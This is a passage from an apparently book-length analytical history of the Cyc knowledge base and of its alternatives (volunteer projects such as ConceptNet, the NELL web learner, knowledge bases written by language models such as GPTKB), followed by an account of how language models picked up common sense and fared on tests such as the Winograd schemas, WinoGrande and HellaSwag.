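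Published counts from later years vary too much to settle the matter. The magazine profile *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (March 2016) gave 15 million rules, while a count for 2017 gives about 24.5 million assertions. If both counted the same thing, a staff of 70 would have added some 136,000 assertions each in a year or so, about nine times the usual rate. Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives about 25 million assertions and adds that Cyc "easily has trillions" of usable pieces of knowledge. The trillions include what the engine can infer, so that figure is a poor measure of how much people entered.

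### Tests by outsiders

The size of a knowledge base does not show how well it works, and Cyc had few independent tests. Liu writes that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, the shared sets of questions that researchers use to compare systems.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in April 1994 and published an account of what he saw. In one prepared demonstration, Cyc searched a small collection of photographs by the meaning of their captions. When someone asked for a person relaxing, it found a photograph of men in beachwear with surfboards, although the caption did not mention relaxing. Pratt also tried everyday questions of his own and found large gaps. One visit is not enough to establish a success rate, but these gaps appeared nearly ten years into the project, a few months before the date Lenat had jokingly set for machines to learn.

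The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organized larger tests. In its High Performance Knowledge Bases program, which began in the late 1990s, teams built systems to answer questions about an imagined international crisis and to solve military problems, such as how to get past a destroyed bridge. Cycorp worked with one of the two main teams. *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Paul Cohen and colleagues, 1999) measured how much the builders reused existing knowledge and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped much more than others. Reuse is a more informative measure of Cyc than the number of assertions, because a shared store was meant to reduce how much each new project had to enter.

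DARPA's next program, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to do without specialists in logic. Cycorp and a rival team led by the research institute SRI International built tools that biologists used to enter material from a cell biology textbook. Cycorp's tool used a dialogue in English and prompted the biologist to clarify anything it could not interpret. If such tools worked well, far more people could enter knowledge, and training them would cost less. But a person still had to supply each piece, so success would have sped up the first stage of Lenat's plan without starting the second.

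The clearest figures come from Project Halo, which the investor Paul Allen's company Vulcan funded. Noah Friedland and colleagues (2004) describe its pilot phase in *Project Halo*. Teams from Cycorp, SRI and the German company Ontoprise each had a few months to encode the same 70 pages of an advanced high school chemistry course. Their systems then took an exam of unseen questions and had to explain their answers in readable English. Chemists graded the answers and the explanations. Cycorp's system scored lowest, but all three did about as well as a typical student, which was impressive for programs that reasoned from explicit statements.

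Encoding the material cost about $10,000 per page, or around $700,000 for the 70 pages. At Cyc's average of $100,000 per person-year, $10,000 pays for 25 working days, whereas the 1985 plan had allowed one day per paragraph. A page of chemistry is much harder to encode than a page of an encyclopedia, because the system has to solve problems and not just recall what the page states. But Cyc's foundation was supposed to make this kind of knowledge easy to add.

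Of the three teams, only Cycorp had spent nearly twenty years building a general store of common sense, and this gave it no visible advantage. The result does not show that the store was useless, because a chemistry exam depends mostly on specialist rules and hardly at all on knowing about weddings or peanut butter. A better test would have given all three systems everyday questions written by outsiders.

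### Customers

In 1995 Lenat expected Cyc to improve ordinary software. If a sentence described someone resting his toes on a "warm rough wooden sock", a word processor could detect that "sock" should probably be "dock". Within a decade, he thought, it might even detect when an author promised to discuss something later and never did. Besides the prototype that checked databases for errors, he had one that combined information from several databases.

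Cycorp's customers wanted more specialized things. The 2016 magazine profile reported that the bank Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its internal computer systems, and also named the National Security Agency and the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. The clinic wanted Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example of a doctor who asks for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation to drain fluid from around the heart. Cyc was to return suitable patients and the reasoning that led to each one.

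A visible chain of reasoning is valuable in a hospital, where a doctor may need to check why the system chose a patient. But the developers first had to add new medical information to the knowledge base and build a new interface for the doctors. In the same article, Lenat attributed the commercial launch partly to Cyc's "doneness" and said that most of what remained to be added concerned particular fields, such as finance or oncology. The original plan was for a finished Cyc to read the oncology textbooks itself.

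Liu concludes that all known commercial uses of Cyc relied on standard methods for expert systems, combining data and retrieving information, and that companies such as Oracle and IBM offered comparable services. There is little public evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage, though customers like banks and intelligence agencies rarely publish it. Liu also estimates that about half of Cycorp's money came from military and intelligence agencies before 2010, and that all of it has come from commercial work since 2016.

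Lenat died on August 31, 2023, but Cycorp stayed in business, and in 2025 Liu still described it as unusually stable for a small technology company. By then it had supported itself through commercial work for nine years. Liu saw no sign that Cyc would ever become generally intelligent.

### Why learning never took over

Cyc acquired some knowledge with the help of programs. In the mid-2000s Cycorp built a system that searched the web for possible facts, turned them into formal assertions and checked them for consistency with the knowledge base. It produced assertions faster than a trained employee could write them. People still reviewed the results, but the automatic checks cut their work by about 90 percent. This was progress in the direction Lenat had predicted, though the system mostly gathered the simple facts that people write down.

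One explanation for the failure is that Cyc still had too little knowledge. Lenat's own thresholds allow a partial check. Cyc passed 10 million assertions, the break-even point he expected in 1991, without any sign of a takeoff. It has never come near the 100 million of his 2001 forecast, so one can still argue, as Hanson did in 2011, that it may need more knowledge.

Another possibility is that the format was wrong. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge, but thought Cyc had shown that logic alone was too narrow a framework for that knowledge. By 2010, researchers working with a version of Cyc had found more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion. At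 15,000 assertions per person-year, the average assertion took eight minutes in all. The format therefore slowed hand entry, but this does not show that a faster format would have led to independent learning.

Cyc's general reasoning engine was also too slow for most purposes, so the staff wrote special engines for particular kinds of problems, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. Wolfram recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem, a view close to Bar-Hillel's old objection. If slow inference was what held Cyc back, giving it far more computing time should have made it a much better reader.

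The last explanation is that the premise was false, and that a store of assertions does not speed up learning enough to replace the people who enter them. The small rise in output per person fits this explanation best, but it also fits the other three, because too little knowledge, a clumsy format or a slow engine could each have kept the system dependent on its staff.

Two fairly simple experiments could have separated some of these explanations. Cycorp could have given Cyc the same unfamiliar texts to read with 1 million, 10 million and 30 million assertions loaded, and counted how many correct assertions it extracted each time. A steep rise would have supported Lenat's claim that Cyc needed more knowledge, and no rise would have been strong evidence against it. Repeating the test with a hundred times as much computing time would have shown how much of the trouble came from slow inference.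 Cycorp published little about its engines, and no such comparison is known. The public evidence rules out Lenat's timetable and his early thresholds, but it can't show whether the format was bad or the premise was false.

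## Cheaper ways of filling a knowledge base

Lenat's plan required a large store of common sense, but experts didn't necessarily have to write it. From about 2000, other researchers tried to fill knowledge bases using volunteers, extraction programs and finally language models. They cut the price of a statement from several dollars to a small fraction of a cent. But the extraction programs mostly collected facts about named people, places and companies. The first method to produce millions of common sense statements as accurate as those written by people relied on a language model, which had already learned from text.

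### Volunteers

Push Singh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues opened the Open Mind Common Sense website in 2000. Anyone could contribute, because the site accepted ordinary English. Singh's *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* presented this as a deliberate alternative to formal logic, which few volunteers could have written. The site offered 30 activities, many of which asked people to complete a sentence such as "A knife is used for ...". By 2004 more than 14,000 people had entered over 700,000 sentences. If each sentence took half a minute, typing them all took about three person-years.

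A program cannot reason directly from such sentences, so the project turned them into a network of relations called ConceptNet. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, describe the conversion in three steps.

1. About fifty extraction rules look for known sentence forms. From "The effect of falling off a bike is you get hurt", a rule takes the two phrases on either side of "is" and links them by the relation `EffectOf`.
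2. The program corrects spelling, drops words like "the", and reduces plurals and past tenses to a basic form, so that "apples" and "apple" become one concept.
3. It merges duplicates, counts how often people entered each one, connects variants such as "bike" and "bicycle", and generalizes. If most of the fruits it knows are sweet, it adds that fruit is sweet.

One sentence can yield several relations. For example, "A lime is a sour fruit" says both that a lime is a fruit and that it is sour. The second relation conflicts with the generalization that fruit is sweet, but ConceptNet keeps both and gives inferred statements less weight than statements people typed.

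The result had 1.6 million assertions, about as many as Cyc was reporting at the time. But some 1.25 million were generic links, which record only that two ideas go together, such as bad breath and mint. Only about 400,000 had a specific meaning, fewer than the number of sentences the volunteers had typed. Human judges rated 75 percent of a sample of the original sentences as largely true, and 84 percent as things a person would know by high school. Volunteers also entered some facts that aren't common sense, such as "Eritrea is part of Africa".

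A relation between two phrases can express much less than a rule in CycL. ConceptNet cannot express the rule about seeing people's noses, which needs variables and a condition. It also does not distinguish the senses of a word, so potato chips and computer chips share an entry. Its builders accepted these limits because they wanted loose association rather than proof. A program that reads "I got fired today" can follow links from being fired to having no money, and from there to food and shelter, and guess that the writer is unhappy. Another program turned "I want to get rid of the mice in my kitchen" into a web search for pest control.

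ConceptNet also offers some evidence on how much common sense there is. Of the assertions that came directly from volunteers, 85 percent came up only once. If the other 15 percent came up three times each on average, about 65 percent of all contributions were one-offs. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical rule, then puts the chance that the next contribution would be new at about 65 percent. Some of this variety is only wording, since "buy food" and "purchase groceries" count separately. Even so, the volunteers were far from running out of new things to say.

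### Programs that harvest text

Extraction programs collect knowledge from text that people wrote for other reasons, instead of from volunteers. The simplest ones use fixed patterns, like the "birds such as robins" pattern described earlier. More powerful ones learn their own patterns. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, built an early version in 1998 that started with a few books, each paired with its author. It found web pages that mentioned a known pair, recorded the words and formatting around it, and searched for other pairs in the same surroundings. It then used the new pairs to find more patterns, and those patterns to find more pairs.

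Such a loop needs almost no labor, but it easily goes wrong. In a lecture, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (2010) gave the example of a program that starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino as cities. It learns the pattern "live in X", which finds San Francisco but also "denial", from the phrase "live in denial". From "denial" it learns the pattern "traits such as X", and then adds "anxiety" and "selfish" to its list of cities.

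Mitchell's group tried to prevent this with the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which ran day and night from January 2010. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The group gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL then searched a collection of 500 million web pages, and the web itself, for more examples.

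NELL learned all of these together so that each could correct the others. Its builders specified what kinds of thing each relation connects and which categories exclude each other, so that it would not list a known city as a sports team. Four components proposed new facts in different ways. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X", one extracted facts from lists and tables, one used the form of words (a name ending in "-ism" may be an art movement), and one used stored facts to derive rules, such as that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

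NELL accepted a proposal if one component assigned it more than 90 percent confidence, or if several components supported it with less. The phrase learner set its confidence at 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted phrases in which a candidate appeared. This formula treats each phrase as separate evidence that is wrong half the time. One phrase gave 50 percent confidence and three gave 87.5 percent, so a candidate needed four phrases to be accepted without support from another component.

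In 67 days NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges estimated that 74 percent were correct overall, but the share fell steeply over that period. The last column below is the number of new beliefs multiplied by the share that was correct in a sample of 100.

| Rounds | New beliefs | Correct in sample | Correct beliefs, roughly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 79,700 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 55,300 |
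| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 43,400 |

Carlson and colleagues attributed the decline partly to NELL learning the easiest facts first. But NELL's mistakes also led to further mistakes. It had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From web pages about browsers, it then learned to treat the phrase "X are enabled in", as in "cookies are enabled in", as a sign that X is a baked good, and this phrase turned up "persistent cookies". The component that classifies phrases by the form of their words gave the same result, because the phrase ends in "cookies". With two components in agreement, NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good. This version never removed an entry it had accepted, and it used each one as an example in later rounds.

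The safeguard failed here because both components relied on the same word. Spam caused similar errors. In the last third of the run, NELL added 2,472 entries to its card game category, including "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and none of the 25 that the judges sampled was a card game. In other categories, such as scientists and record labels, NELL's accuracy stayed near 100 percent throughout the run.

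These figures bear on Lenat's first premise, because NELL used what it knew to learn more, which Cyc hardly did. By Lenat's reasoning, learning should have sped up as the knowledge base grew, but the number of correct new beliefs fell by almost half between the first and last thirds of the run. The premise could still hold for a larger knowledge base, since NELL ran for only 67 days and knew far less than Lenat thought necessary. But the premise doesn't account for errors, which a program that learns from its own output has to remove at least as fast as it adds them. People did very little of that work for NELL, spending a few minutes every ten rounds approving or rejecting its rules, though its builders planned to give it 10 to 15 minutes of help a day.

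NELL ran for about eight years, until 2018, and collected more than 80 million beliefs held with varying confidence. Some were everyday knowledge, such as that people serve tea with biscuits, but most of the early ones were not. About 95 percent of the first 242,453 only put something in a category, such as the Fording River among rivers. Its builders had relied on the web stating the same fact many times in different words. The web does this for facts about sports teams and capital cities, but much less for what everyone already knows, so Lenat's first objection to text was fair against programs of this kind.

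Some programs looked for common sense more directly by searching for words like "because". In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) mention one that found 314 million pairs of causes and effects this way. They add that earlier automatic collections of common sense had been considerably worse than those written by people.

### What a statement costs

*How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) estimated the cost per statement of several knowledge bases. A triple is a statement in three parts, such as "Dublin, capital of, Ireland". For Cyc, Paulheim divided a total cost of $120 million by the number of assertions. For Freebase, a database edited by volunteers, he priced the volunteers' time. For DBpedia and YAGO, which programs extract largely from Wikipedia, he estimated the cost mainly from the amount of program code behind them.

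| Knowledge base | Main method | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---:|
| Cyc | Paid experts | About $5.70 |
| Freebase | Volunteers | About $2.25 |
| NELL | Learning patterns from the web | About 14 cents |
| DBpedia | Extraction from Wikipedia | About 2 cents |
| YAGO | Extraction from Wikipedia and a dictionary | Under 1 cent |

At these prices, 100 million statements would cost about $570 million by Cyc's method, $14 million by NELL's, and less than $1 million by YAGO's. Writing statements by hand makes sense only if they are more useful than those the cheaper methods produce.

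The programs behind DBpedia and YAGO are cheap partly because Wikipedia's volunteers had already arranged many facts in boxes beside the articles, which nobody had done for the facts about noses and peanut butter. Paulheim's figures also leave out the cost of writing Wikipedia. A fact about Dublin helps answer only a few questions, while the rule about noses applies to every pair of people. However, someone has to work out the rule's conditions and exceptions. At Lenat's 80 minutes per rule and Cyc's average of $100,000 per person-year, a carefully tested rule costs about $67, more than ten times Paulheim's average for Cyc.

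An error in a general rule also does more harm than an error in a single fact. A program that records that dropped objects rise will be wrong about every dropped object, whereas the wrong capital for one country affects only answers about that country. A store in which a quarter of the statements are false may still be good enough for a search engine that shows its results to a person. It is far more dangerous for an inference engine, because when a conclusion depends on five statements, each with a 74 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 22 percent.

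### Language models as authors

West and colleagues found a way to get common-sense statements for a fraction of a cent each. They started from ATOMIC, for which paid online workers had written "if-then" statements about everyday events. A typical entry has an event, a relation and a result. For example, if X starts running, the effect is that X gets in shape. West and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 to write more such statements.

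West and colleagues first chose 100 good events from ATOMIC and showed GPT-3 ten of them at a time, as a numbered list for it to continue. This produced 165,000 different events. For each event, they gave GPT-3 a few worked examples and asked for ten results under each of seven relations, including what the person wants afterwards, what the person needed beforehand and what might get in the way. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.46 million statements, at a cost of about $6,000. The comparable part of ATOMIC had about 609,000 statements and, by their estimate, cost roughly $40,000.

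Human judges accepted 78.5 percent of GPT-3's statements and 86.8 percent of statements written by people. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected human verdicts on 10,000 of the machine's statements and trained a second, smaller network to predict them. This "critic" filtered out statements such as "X cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt." With the strictest filter, 2.5 million statements remained, and the judges accepted 96.4 percent. If each verdict cost the 17 cents that West and colleagues paid for a judging task, an acceptable statement cost about a third of a cent, compared with nearly 8 cents for one written by people.

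This is good evidence on price and accuracy, but only for a narrow range of common sense. All seven relations concern people's actions, motives and reactions, and West and colleagues left physical and temporal common sense to later work. Their judges also agreed with one another only moderately. The cost excludes what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3. That is reasonable for someone deciding how to fill a knowledge base today, but not for a comparison with everything Cyc spent.

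Later projects applied the idea to facts about the world in general. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked the model GPT-4o-mini for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They then queried it about other names in the answers, such as MIT, and repeated the process. Within three steps they had reached Kyoto. After ten steps, the resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, had 101 million triples about 2.9 million things. Building it took 27 hours and cost $3,500.

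Its accuracy was doubtful. Another language model, rather than a person, checked a sample of the triples against web search results and classified 31 percent as true, 61 percent as plausible and 7 percent as false. GPT-4o-mini also made up fictional characters by adding numbers to names. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that the 101 million triples don't measure how much the model knows, because the builders cut the search off at the tenth step and ran it only once, in English.

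The next version used a stronger model, GPT-4.1. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) checked 100 of its triples by hand and found 75 percent correct and 14 percent incorrect. They could not judge the rest, mostly because parts of the triples made no sense.

Both versions identified things by name alone, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* became one entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) solved most of this by giving each thing a number and a short description. When a new triple mentions "Munich", the program finds the most similar entries and uses a language model to check whether the triple refers to one of them. "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich" is unlikely to mean the city, so the film gets its own entry. These comparisons made the run slow, and it took 70 days. The program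 also had to finish with the first mention of an unfamiliar name before handling the next, because processing both at once would have created two entries for the same thing.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that people checked 200 of the new triples against the web and found 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false.

| Knowledge base | Language model | Statements | People judged correct | Cost |
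|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| West and colleagues, unfiltered | GPT-3 | 6.46 million | 78.5% | About $6,000 |
| West and colleagues, filtered | GPT-3 and a critic | 2.5 million | 96.4% | About $6,000, plus 10,000 verdicts |
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | No human check | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75% | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | 94.5% | $6,992 |

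The last two versions cost almost the same per correct triple, about 0.019 cents, so the gain in 2026 was in accuracy rather than price. GPTKB 2.0 has more statements than Cyc had in 2022, but it is another encyclopedia. Its builders had the first version follow up only named things, because early attempts had strayed into phrases and translations. It therefore contains little about everyday things such as noses. It does go beyond existing encyclopedias, since about 37 percent of the things in a sample had no entry in Wikidata, the large public database related to Wikipedia.

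In all of these projects, a machine learned before the knowledge base was built, which reverses the order Lenat predicted. GPT-3 had already learned from text when West and colleagues used it to write a common-sense knowledge base. They described the older practice as going from human to corpus to machine, and their own as "from-machine-to-corpus-to-machine".

A defender of Lenat could cite the last step in that phrase. West and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, on the filtered statements. Judges then accepted 87.5 percent of the conclusions it drew about new events, compared with 73.3 percent for GPT-3 and 45.1 percent for GPT-2 XL without the extra training. A store of explicit statements can thus make a small learner much better at one kind of common sense, as the first premise would suggest. But GPT-2 XL had already learned from ordinary text, and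 so had the larger model that produced the statements.

GPTKB had a different purpose, which was to find out what a language model knows. This is hard to do by asking the model one question at a time. Having the triples in a database made it possible to search for every marriage GPT-4.1 had mentioned and check whether it was also recorded for the other spouse. Usually it was not, although a single rule in Cyc would have supplied every missing entry.

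## What language models learned from text alone

Language models learned a good deal of common sense from text, even though they could not interpret it at first. Lenat had rejected text as a source of common sense because he thought a program needed common sense before it could read. By the end of 2019, one language model correctly interpreted about 90 percent of a set of sentences that researchers had written to require common sense. How reliably the models of 2026 use such knowledge is less certain, as is whether an explicit store of it would improve them.

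Besides the box and the pen, Lenat offered the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" means the police, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators, even though the grammar stays the same. He also gave an example of translation into Japanese, which has no single word for liquid water. Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when the kettle whistles, pours water into her teacup. A translator has to know that the water was cold the first time and hot the second. Such questions are trivial for anyone who knows a few things about police, pens and kettles, but Lenat thought they were beyond statistics.

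Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that such problems never run out. Researchers could give a program the knowledge it needed for one sample text, but it would need more for the next page. They opened that day's *Wall Street Journal* and found the lead story describing a lawsuit largely in physical metaphors, such as a "battle" in which a court "dismantled" a company's protection. A program that took these words literally would learn nonsense.

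### What writers leave out

Lenat also objected to text because writers leave common sense out. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) called the resulting distortion reporting bias and measured it in about a trillion words of web text.

| Expression | Occurrences |
|---|---:|
| "his", "her", "my" or "your" eyes | 18,455,030 |
| "his", "her", "my" or "your" spleen | 47,216 |
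| "murdered" | 2,843,529 |
| "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 |
| "was on time" | 23,997 |

A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would infer that people murder about four times as often as they breathe and are hardly ever on time. The bias would also distort its estimates of risk. In 2006 American motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and airplanes 83 times, but plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

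Gordon and Van Durme traced the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People mention a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is yellow. They also prefer to write about what interests them. They may never state some facts, such as that nobody can walk through a wall, perhaps because they learn them before they learn to speak.

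Knowledge entered by hand can also have this problem. Gordon and Van Durme repeat Lenat's story that Cyc once concluded everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had entries only for famous people from that time. People who depend on language for a fact can be misled in a similar way. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals match the inadequate information about color in what sighted people say.

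Text can imply facts that nobody states. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often do break, and "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people usually sleep at least once a day. Gordon and Van Durme proposed that extraction programs look for such constructions.

Writers also leave out different things. In an example Lenat gave in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Douglas Lenat*, a man robs a bank and then receives a 20-year sentence, and the reader has to infer the arrest, the trial and the verdict. A reporter covering the trial may describe the verdict at length and barely mention the robbery, so a large enough collection of reports contains every step, even if no single report does. For facts that all the reporters omit, such as that the robber was awake at the time, a learner has only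 the indirect traces.

### How predicting words can uncover unstated facts

A language model can pick up these traces without a separate rule for each kind. Suppose a model is being trained on the sentence "The box is in the pen, next to the sheep."

1. After "next to the", the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If its weights capture little more than which words often appear near "pen", then "paper" gets a high probability and "sheep" perhaps 1 in 1,000.
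2. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next. The penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. For p = 1/1,000, this is about 10 bits.
3. The program changes the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.
4. It repeats the process on billions of other passages, in which people put pens in boxes, cartridges in pens, and dogs, troughs and piglets in pens.

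Weights that encode roughly how big things are, and use this to distinguish the two kinds of pen, improve predictions in all the passages, while weights that suit only one passage do little for the others. If these weights raise the probability of "sheep" to 1 in 10, the penalty falls to about 3.3 bits.

The model can learn from a sentence without first understanding it, so it avoids Lenat's circle. No one has to write down that most boxes are too big to fit in a writing pen. The sizes of things influence what people do with them, and therefore which words follow which, so a model that represents sizes can predict words better. Lenat was right that counting neighboring words would not settle his examples, but he did not foresee what statistics could do when a program uses a whole passage and adjusts billions of weights.

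The example shows how a model could learn the fact, but it might instead learn something narrower, such as that "is in the pen" usually refers to livestock. With either, the model could interpret the sentence about the sheep correctly, but the narrower rule would lead it to the wrong kind of pen in "The cartridge is in the pen". Only tests on unfamiliar sentences can show what a particular model has learned.

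Some researchers doubted that even a perfect predictor would learn any meaning, because it sees only the form of language. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) gives a theoretical argument that it could, based on Grice's maxim against redundancy. Someone who has just written "Fred owns a dog" has no reason to add "Fred owns an animal". If writers always avoid such repetition, the probabilities of pairs of sentences reveal which sentences follow from which. On this account, an ideal model could learn from what writers leave out, even though those omissions make text look like a poor source.

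Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real models. The test used sentence probabilities to tell whether one sentence followed from another, and it did so well above chance across many models and sets of sentences. But it worked in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted, because the theory did not properly account for how much people repeat themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models learn something about meaning than that they learn it the way the theory describes.

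Colors offer a more direct check, because people agree about the color of a carrot but rarely mention it. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) used people's answers about the usual colors of objects, rather than biased text, as its standard, and found that the language models of the time did no better than simple word counts. One of them, RoBERTa, ranked green as the most likely color of bananas.

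Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. The full set has 521 objects and eleven possible colors. For the 198 objects with one typical color, these were the scores:

| Source of the answer | Typical color correct |
|---|---:|
| Word counts from digitized books | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 19.7% |
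| GPT-3, largest version | 82.3% |
| PaLM, largest version | 80.8% |

The prompts for the GPT-3 and PaLM models began with five solved examples. Larger versions of these models gave answers closer to human judgments, while their agreement with the word counts stopped rising or fell. Of ten PaLM answers scored as errors, only one, red picnic baskets, was clearly a mistake. The rest came from ambiguous questions or the test's design. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that the training text included longer passages that revealed the colors. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained on text can only reproduce the text's bias. But it covers only one simple property, and *Event knowledge in large language models* found that reporting bias still made it hard for the models of 2022 to tell likely events from unlikely but possible ones.

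### The Winograd schemas

Lenat's sentence about the police is a variant of one about city councilmen refusing demonstrators a permit, from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on understanding language. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed turning such sentences into a test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the test's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Several of them helped create the test, so their account is unusually frank about its faults.

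A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known one, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Because a test uses one sentence of each pair at random, a program that always picks the nearest noun gets half right, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that simple word associations would solve. A sentence about a race car passing a school bus because it was going so fast would not qualify, since "race car" and "fast" often appear together.

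The only contest took place in 2016. Six systems had to identify what 60 ambiguous pronouns from existing texts referred to, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge, but their builders had entered only what the published examples required, and these systems did no better than chance on new examples.

Two years later Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used language models without a knowledge base. For the trophy sentence, their method replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chooses the more probable version. The models got 63.7 percent of the standard set of 273 sentences right. *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018) replied that methods based on data could not be serious models of the reasoning people use to interpret pronouns. This was a reasonable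 objection to calling 63.7 percent common sense, but the scores soon rose.

| Year | Model | Extra training | 273 Winograd sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le | None | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% | – |
| 2019 | BERT | Pronoun examples | 72.5% | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5 | WinoGrande and other tests | – | 91.3% |
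| | People | | 92.1% (143 of the sentences) | 94% |

WinoGrande is a larger set of about 44,000 sentences that paid online workers wrote in 2019. Its designers used a program to remove sentences that a model could solve from accidental patterns in the wording. They hoped the test would then stay difficult until machines had common sense, but models came close to human scores within two years.

In HellaSwag, another test from 2019, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday activity. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who introduced the test in *HellaSwag*, chose machine-written wrong endings that fooled the models of the time. People scored above 95 percent, and the best model scored below 48 percent. By March 2023, GPT-4 had reached 95.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

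Language models took 17 months to get from Trinh and Le's models in June 2018 to 90 percent on the Winograd sentences in November 2019. From the same starting point, the near-human WinoGrande score of 2021 took about three years, and GPT-4's HellaSwag score took nearly five. All three periods are shorter than the decade Lenat planned for hand entry. The comparison favors the models because it leaves out decades of earlier research on neural networks and the time it took for so much text to appear online. But even if we count both approaches from 1984, the models passed these tests while Cycorp was still adding to its knowledge base.

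### Leaked answers and superficial cues

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he had been right. They cite Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, accidental clues in the sentences, and answers that had leaked into the training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, existing models scored significantly lower.

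Some of the clues are easy to find. One sentence says that Joe has sold his house, bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. A web search in 2021 reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and 2 for "moving out of his new house", so a program can correctly choose the old house without knowing what it means to sell a house. Another study found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273.

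These 37 easy sentences make little difference to the best score of 2019, RoBERTa's 90.1 percent (246 correct sentences). If RoBERTa got all 37 right, it still solved 209 of the other 236, or 88.6 percent. Subtler clues might remain, but the obvious ones cannot explain most of the result.

Leaked answers are harder to rule out, because the schemas had been on the web since about 2011 and the models learned from web text. However, the scored questions in a related test called WNLI came from schemas that nobody had released before. The same RoBERTa model got 85.6 percent of them right, another model reached 89 percent in 2019, and people scored 96.1 percent. The models therefore did well on sentences whose answers they could not have read in the published collection, though they made about three times as many errors as people.

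WinoGrande has different faults. Some of its sentences contain their own answers, such as one in which square tablecloths did not cover round tables because the tablecloths were square. The filtering program often removed only one sentence of a pair, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 percent of the remaining sentences had no partner. Without the partner, a test cannot show that the model responded to the one word that changes the answer.

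A simple remedy is to score by pairs, counting a pair as right only if both halves are right. A program that ignores the changed word, and so gives the same answer to both halves, gets 50 percent of the sentences right but none of the pairs. One that gets 90 percent of the sentences right gets between 80 and 90 percent of the pairs right, depending on how often two errors fall in the same pair.

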